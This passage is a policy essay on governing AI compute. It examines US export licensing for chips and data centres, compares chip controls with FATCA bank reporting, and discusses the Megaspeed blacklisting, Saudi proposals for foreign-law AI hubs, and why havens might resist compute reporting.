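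Under this rule, which is part of export law, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing to certain foreign companies. The threshold is the 12,000,000 TPP discussed earlier. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and officials decide applications case by case.

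The rule applies to foreign companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, and to those whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. The embargo list covers more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. So a Chinese group can't avoid the rule by renting through an Irish subsidiary. The rule would not apply to the Irish company in the earlier example, however dangerous its model, because India is not on the list.

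In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids finding out. The rule also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This resembles a bank's duty to look behind a shell company, but the data centre investigates only to learn whether it needs a licence.

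An operator can't necessarily avoid the threshold by splitting work among buildings, because the rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work as a single system. Suppose an operator supplies Chinese companies with 10 million TPP, or about 630 H100s, from each of two sites. Neither site reaches the threshold alone, but their total of 20 million does if they are linked. Morrison Foerster suggest operators consider keeping the machines for such customers separate from the rest.

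The duty continues after the chips are sold. If a data centre bought its chips to serve local businesses and later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence, even if the present owner had no part in the purchase. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

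A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips might go on to buyers or uses that American law doesn't allow. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if whoever exports or transfers the chips files certain reports. Microsoft could thus equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this part of the rule, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The reports required for this exemption would not replace a provider's reports on who rented the machines and how much computing each customer used.

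Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require new licences for chip exports to them, or lower their status under American export law. It may also temporarily ban exports to people and companies involved in the evasion, or put them on the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users. A data centre in Malaysia will therefore learn more about its customers, and the United States will see some of that information in licence applications. But the published requirements don't create an annual exchange of customers' computing totals or make the United States share what it learns with Malaysia or the many other countries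 an AI model might harm.

### Chips compared with dollars

The United States could use chip licences to obtain reports, and it has already moved in that direction. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), when it began to consider exports of some chips to China case by case, it made approval depend partly on whether recipients checked their customers to keep banned parties from gaining remote access. In November 2025 the Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to chip exports for Humain, a Saudi company, and G42, an Emirati one. A future licence could require an annual report on every large customer, which would come close to FATCA for a locally owned site that wants American chips.

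Withholding applies to each new payment, so a bank that stops reporting can lose 30 per cent of its next dividend. A licence lacks this advantage, because a data centre that stops reporting still has its chips, which may work for years. The rule's provision on later changes of use makes some of that conduct illegal, but an official in Washington has to find out about it before anyone can enforce the provision.

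The threat to withhold future chips is still valuable because each generation is much faster than the last. A B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance of an H100, so a provider that could buy only H100s would soon struggle to compete. But a provider that already has enough computing power for one dangerous training run could finish it before the loss of new chips mattered.

FATCA withholding also brings money into the US Treasury, while refusing a licence loses an American chip company a sale. Withholding can take part of a bank's income but leaves the bank to decide whether to comply, whereas a refused licence stops the purchase. The US government may hesitate to block a friendly country's purchase over a missing report. The customer may also turn to Chinese chips, while banks found it much harder to replace investments in dollars.

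American chip policy has changed often, too. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025, and the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of some chip exports to China in January, and the restrictions on remote access came ten months later. FATCA, by contrast, has been in force throughout. A foreign government might reasonably hesitate to set up a reporting agency to meet an American condition that could disappear within a year.

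### Megaspeed and the reports nobody received

The Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed International illustrates what can happen without regular reports. It supplies computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China in violation of American export controls. According to Johnson, reports put its chip deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business" (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

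On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by American export law, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. The listing is based on a significant risk that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing doesn't state that any diversion occurred. The American and Singaporean investigations were still open the next day, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

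Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling chips, which is a separate matter from renting them to Chinese companies. The American government had long treated such rentals as outside its export controls, although Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule makes contestable assertions about whether past rentals were legal. Megaspeed may therefore have broken the law by moving chips, or it may only have run a business that many American politicians disliked.

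No rule appears to have required Megaspeed to tell Singapore, Malaysia or the United States each year who its customers were and how many chips each had. The governments had to investigate instead. According to the American account in ABC News, the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents visited its sites with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. These investigations are much like the older tax system, in which governments requested information about particular taxpayers.

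Annual reports might have raised questions sooner. Suppose Nvidia's records show 10,000 accelerators sold to a provider, but the provider reports only 6,000. An agency with both figures would ask where the other 4,000 are. They might be in storage until a building opens, or in another country.

But in this case the provider filing the reports is also the suspect. A bank has no obvious reason to lie about a depositor's balance, whereas a provider that had smuggled 4,000 chips could invent customers who were renting them. Exchanging information would help if the customers' home states asked them whether they had really rented the machines. China would have to ask the Chinese customers, and it might see no reason to help enforce an American ban.

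### A foreign regulator by treaty

Some governments have gone further than exchanging reports and let foreign law apply inside a data centre. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important government records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg so that they would survive an invasion or a cyberattack at home. Under a 2017 treaty, Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission.

Saudi Arabia has proposed extending the idea to commercial AI. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025, with three kinds of hub:

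- A private hub would serve a foreign government, which would use it under its own laws and under an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub would also need an agreement between the two governments, but a company would run it and could serve other customers under the foreign state's law.
- A virtual hub would belong to a provider in Saudi Arabia, but the law of a designated foreign state would govern the customers' content, and Saudi authorities would help to carry out that state's court orders.

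An extended hub comes closest to solving the haven problem. If France were the foreign state and French law required compute reports from data centres under its authority, a provider in Riyadh could owe the same report as one in Marseille. France would have to write its law to cover the hub, and the agreement would have to let French officials check the machines. Otherwise the site could end up with less supervision than an ordinary Saudi data centre, because the Saudi regulator would have stepped back and no French regulator would have replaced it.

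A virtual hub would probably not produce compute reports. The foreign law would apply to the customer's content, such as its data and models, while the useful facts about compute are in the provider's own records of chips and hours. Court orders also usually concern a named customer who is already under suspicion. And since these hubs are meant to reassure customers that the host government won't read their data, customers with something to hide might choose the foreign law that required the least disclosure. For a private hub used by a foreign army, the closest thing to a regulator would be the army's own government, which could inspect it.

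### Why a haven might refuse

A government could give respectable reasons for declining to join a compute agreement. The data centre is on its land and uses its electricity and water, and foreign officials would decide what businesses there must disclose. The government could also point to the American rule, under which a country can face penalties over conduct that its own law permits.

Singapore and Malaysia are not havens in the sense used here, and both have cooperated over Megaspeed. Singapore's government called the country a trusted business hub and said it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It was also looking for ways to keep advanced chips available to legitimate businesses (Ardent, 2026, *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data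 Centers*). Malaysia has required permits for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, and was checking whether chips imported by Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, had left the country lawfully. After the Entity List decision, it told its data centres not to host or serve the seven blacklisted companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). These measures cover the movement of chips and a few blacklisted companies, so they don't give either government a regular picture of who is renting computing power.

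A country may also refuse to require reports because it fears losing business. A Southeast Asian country that drove away its Chinese customers could be left with half-used data centres and power stations, and the first country to require reports could lose customers to a neighbour that didn't. Tax havens objected to ending bank secrecy for the same reason, and the OECD responded by getting many financial centres to commit to the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) at around the same time. A compute agreement would need a similar arrangement among the countries that compete for data centres.

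The haven would also want to know what it gets for sharing compute reports. A country that joins the CRS can receive data on its own taxpayers, but this is of little use to the Cayman Islands, which have no income tax and send data without asking for any back. They joined because staying out would have damaged their access to the financial system, so a haven with no use for compute reports might also join under enough pressure.

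Most countries, however, would have some use for compute reports, because an AI model trained elsewhere could harm their people too. Under an agreement, the haven could report on its own data centres in exchange for warnings about large training runs in other countries. The United States has not offered such an exchange under its November rule, and it might be reluctant to tell a small country what American companies were training.

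Havens might accept reporting more readily if it were modelled on the FATCA agreements. The provider would report to the haven's own agency, which would pass on only what the agreement required. This would respect the haven's sovereignty and avoid conflicts with its privacy laws, but the agency would need staff who could tell a plausible compute report from an invented one. Some jurisdictions run the CRS badly even with established tax offices. A small country could sign a compute agreement in good faith and still collect poor reports for years, and to US officials that might look much like tolerating evasion.
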